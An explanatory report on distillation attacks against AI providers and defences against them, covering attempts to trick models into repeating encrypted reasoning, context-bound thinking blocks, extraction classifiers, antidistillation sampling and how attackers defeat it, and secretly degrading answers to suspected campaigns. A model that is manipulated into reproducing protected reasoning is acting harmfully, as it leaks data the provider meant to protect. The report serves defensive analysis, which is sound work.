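Encryption does not fully protect the reasoning, because the model has to be able to read it. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that the model can continue from it. An attacker who cannot decrypt the reasoning may therefore try to get the model to repeat it. The model would then be what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using a permission they lack.

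On September 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign of this kind against its own models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

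The 4,000 users sent an average of only four matching prompts each over those two days. No volume limit would have singled them out, and a detector that waits for 50 or 100 queries from one account would not have started working. OpenAI could recognise the campaign because the prompts were unusual and followed the same pattern across accounts.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether all of it was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. Outsiders therefore have less information for judging the attribution than in Anthropic's February cases, where the company at least described the kind of evidence it had used.

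In response, OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the fault that had let encrypted reasoning from one conversation work in another. OpenAI said other companies' models had the same vulnerability, and it shared information with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar vulnerability in August, after the campaign had ended, so the bans may have stopped these attackers before OpenAI fixed the fault they used.

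### Reasoning that works only where it was produced

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each piece of encrypted reasoning, called a thinking block, now works only in the conversation that produced it. When a customer sends a block back, the API checks that the earlier messages, the tools and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) are unchanged. If any of them have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed and let the model answer without it.

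A service can tie data to its context with a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key $k$ can compute. In simplified form, the tag is

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(r,c,m,a)$$

where $r$ is the encrypted reasoning, $c$ the preceding conversation, $m$ the model and $a$ the account. When the block comes back, the service recomputes the tag from the new request. If somebody has changed even one word of the conversation, the tags almost certainly differ. Anthropic's actual rules are more flexible than this formula, since they let linked accounts use each other's blocks.

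The check on context applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them. Exempting older accounts spares established developers, but it presumably makes those accounts more valuable to attackers.

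On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. According to Anthropic's developer page, also titled *Preserved thinking*, "account" means the whole organisation on Anthropic's own API, but an individual AWS account on Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic also restricts transferring reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

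### A comparison with capabilities

A thinking block resembles a capability in classical access control. A system can store Anderson's table of permissions in two ways. It can attach to each object a list of who may use it, or give each subject a set of tickets, called capabilities, for the objects it may use. Saltzer and Schroeder described a capability as unforgeable, so that presenting it proves the right to access the object it names.

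A thinking block is like a capability in that the customer holds it but cannot forge it. Copies of a traditional capability work for anyone, as copies of an API key do, but a block tied to an account is useless to a stranger. The block also gives its holder no right to read its contents, only to return it to the model within the same conversation.

Capabilities are traditionally hard to revoke because the system may not know where all the copies are. Anthropic's API deals with this by also checking the account that produced a block. On recent models, it can leave out the block if that account is no longer in good standing. An attacker who saves conversations before a ban therefore may not be able to continue them from a new account.

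These checks stop an attacker from moving reasoning to a more convenient place, but they only partly solve the confused deputy problem. The model can still read the reasoning in the original conversation, and the attacker can ask for it there.

### What the checks cost developers

Many legitimate programs edit earlier parts of a conversation. An agent that works for hours may replace old messages with a summary so that the conversation fits within the model's limits. Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. On the affected models, developers have to rewrite such programs or use Anthropic's features for summarising conversations and changing tools.

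Removing the affected blocks keeps a program running, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the developer pays for. If a consultant starts a task and passes the saved conversation to an unlinked client, the client's next answer may also be slower and cost more. In return, a leaked conversation is less likely to expose the private information in its reasoning, and unchanged conversations make better use of cached prompts.

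Signature checks can also fail because of a fault at the provider. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident on January 23, months before the new rules, in which customers got "invalid signature" errors. While engineers worked on a fix, Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API, Amazon's platform and Google's. Companies often use several platforms so they can switch when one fails, but in this case switching could cause the error.

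### Blocking attempts and charging for them

Anthropic also screens for attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, the company uses a two-stage classifier with a false positive rate below 0.1%, close to the rate for its safeguards against biological weapons. The classifier runs on Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5, and has blocked several new kinds of attempt. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits.

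The false positives probably mostly affect developers whose requests resemble extraction, such as those who ask for a "reasoning" field in structured output, and most customers may never encounter one.

Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. The effect on attackers is easy to calculate. If each attempt costs $c$ and the service blocks a share $b$ of them, the average cost of one successful attempt is

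$$\frac{c}{1-b}$$

If the service charges for blocked requests and blocks 95% of an attacker's attempts, each success costs the attacker $20c$ on average, where $c$ is the price of one attempt, instead of $c$ without the charge. For an honest customer with an average block rate of 0.1%, the charge adds about 0.1% to the bill. A single mistaken block can still be irritating, because at $8 per million input tokens, a customer who sends a conversation of 100,000 tokens pays 80 cents for a refusal.

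### How much the October defences achieved

Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) that its new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same estimate as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

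A campaign that used to collect a billion reasoning tokens would now collect between 10 million and 100 million. Anthropic calls the evidence early and can count only the extraction it recognises. If attackers have found a method it does not detect, the true reduction is smaller.

A 90% fall in data may also reduce an attacker's gain by much less than 90%. Khilar's more capable student, for example, gained nothing further after the first 100 maths questions. The estimate also leaves out campaigns that collect ordinary answers, such as the step-by-step explanations that DeepSeek requested.

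Anthropic said publicly that its defences also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. Distillers pay for their queries and defences are expensive, so a provider has a financial reason to do nothing. Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences, because otherwise attackers can move to a less protected model.

### Altering the answer

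Output perturbation means changing a model's answers to make them worse as training data but still useful to the customer. Early defences for classifiers changed the confidence scores, often without changing the predicted class.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives a picture 70% for "stop", 20% for "yield" and 10% for "speed limit", and a student model training on its answers currently gives 60%, 25% and 15%. Standard training moves each of the student's class scores in proportion to $y_j-q_j$, the classifier's confidence minus the student's. The true answer therefore raises the score for "stop" (a difference of 0.10) and lowers the other two (−0.05 each). If the service instead returns 55%, 10% and 35%, training lowers the score for "stop" (−0.05) and raises the one for "speed limit" (0.20). A customer who uses only the label sees no change, because "stop" still has the highest confidence.

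An attacker can avoid the false scores by training on labels alone, though this usually takes more queries. A customer who needs the scores can't avoid them, and so gets wrong values such as the 35% for "speed limit".

The defence has to change the text of a language model's answer, because the answer contains no scores to adjust. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways of doing this, such as training the model to write differently or rewriting its reasoning afterwards. The paper examines antidistillation sampling, a 2025 method that interferes with the choice of each token.

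The provider cannot see the attacker's student, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy student, to estimate which tokens would do the most harm. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's parameters, $\ell(\theta)$ its error on some task, and $p_\theta(v)$ the probability it gives to token $v$. Training on $v$ moves the parameters in the direction that makes $v$ more likely. The resulting change in the error is proportional to

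$$\Delta(v)=\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(v)\approx\frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)}(v)-\log p_\theta(v)}{\epsilon}$$

The expression on the right is a shortcut that takes two runs of the proxy instead of a separate calculation for each token in the vocabulary. The provider makes a slightly worse version of the proxy by shifting its parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. The tokens that this worse version favours are those that would make a student worse.

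When the real model chooses a token, the service adds $\lambda\Delta(v)$ to the logarithm of the token's probability. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and at zero the model writes normally. Suppose the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and only the second is harmful to a student, with $\lambda\Delta=1$. The harmful token's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.27, so its probability becomes 23% after normalisation. A token that started at 0.1% would rise only to about 0.3%. The defence therefore mostly chooses among tokens that were already plausible, which is meant to preserve the quality of the text for readers.

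The defence also makes the teacher's answers less accurate for the reader. At the settings Libon and colleagues studied, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

### Which attacker the defence has to stop

These results came from tests against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about such a defence means little without three details about the attacker: the query budget $Q$ (the total number of queries), the data budget $D$ (the number of different prompts) and the interface profile $P$ (what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the output and what the attacker receives).

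They repeated the original tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 5,231 different prompts. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion. They considered only settings at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of the problems correctly.

| Attacker | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once and trains on the raw answers | 5,231 | At stronger settings, the student did worse than with no distillation |
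| Asks once and does simple clean-up of the answers | 5,231 | The student did better than with no distillation at every setting |
| Can send twice as many queries, with clean-up | 10,462 | At the three weakest settings, the defence had almost no effect |
| Also has one extra input option, with up to four times as many queries | Up to 20,924 | At the larger budgets, the defence had almost no effect at any setting |

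The clean-up needs no extra queries and happens on the attacker's computer, where the provider cannot prevent it. The extra input option, which lets a customer write the beginning of the model's answer, raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points. DeepSeek's API offers this option, but Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence could therefore be much weaker on one company's API than on another's.

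The largest budget in these tests is far smaller than the millions of exchanges in real campaigns. Libon and colleagues suggest basing the budget on what an attacker could afford, given the cost of alternatives such as training a similar model from scratch.

They also propose a lower estimate, the matched-utility budget. If the defence makes answers worse, honest customers will have to ask some questions more than once, and an attacker can be expected to do the same. If a question has a chance $p_i$ of a correct answer at each attempt, it takes $1/p_i$ attempts on average, so the budget is

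$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Two questions with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 get 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and 1/0.5 = 2 attempts, about 3.1 in total. A stronger defence lowers the chances, which gives the attacker a larger query budget. With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

The argument assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer. The researchers knew the correct answers to the maths problems, but a customer with a real question usually doesn't know the answer, and may accept a bad one instead of asking again. An attacker would also find it harder to select good answers to open-ended questions than to maths problems. The experiment covers one defence, small models and a single subject, and Libon and colleagues did not try to find the strongest attack. It still shows that the original tests overestimated this defence, because an attacker could have used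 simple clean-up from the start.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

US agencies recommend secretly altering the answers sent to a suspected campaign. The argument for this is that an attacker who gets no refusal has no obvious reason to change tactics, and might spend weeks collecting data of little value.

Anthropic silently made Claude Fable 5's answers worse when it suspected distillation. Researchers and competitors objected that this could spoil evaluations and legitimate development work. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would visibly send suspect queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said an invisible safeguard had been easier to target narrowly and quicker to release, but that it had made the wrong trade-off.

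Evaluations are especially likely to be mistaken for abuse, because a group of accounts running a benchmark can look like a coordinated campaign. If the service altered its answers in response, a company comparing two models might reject the better one, and a researcher might publish an inaccurate score.

Secrecy also hides mistakes from the provider. Customers who get a refusal can complain, which helps the provider notice that a classifier is too strict, but customers who get a subtly worse answer will probably blame the model or their own prompt. If most flags are wrong, most of the altered answers go to honest customers, and the provider might not receive any complaints.

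Attackers are better placed than honest customers to notice. They can include questions whose answers they already know, much like the learner in Canetti and Karchmer's covert verifiable learning. Honest customers have little reason to run such checks on a service they pay for.

Some alterations do less harm. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Anthropic's coding agent, which showed that the API added invented tool descriptions to some sessions. These could contaminate a copied conversation without necessarily making the answer wrong, though developers had no way of knowing about them. A provider can also warn customers in its terms that it may alter answers, but this does not tell them whether their own answers have been altered.

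A provider could secretly alter answers only for accounts that payment records or other strong evidence already link to a campaign. That would spare most honest customers, but the provider could also close the accounts with evidence that strong. The remaining advantage of altering the answers is that the attacker may take longer to open new accounts.
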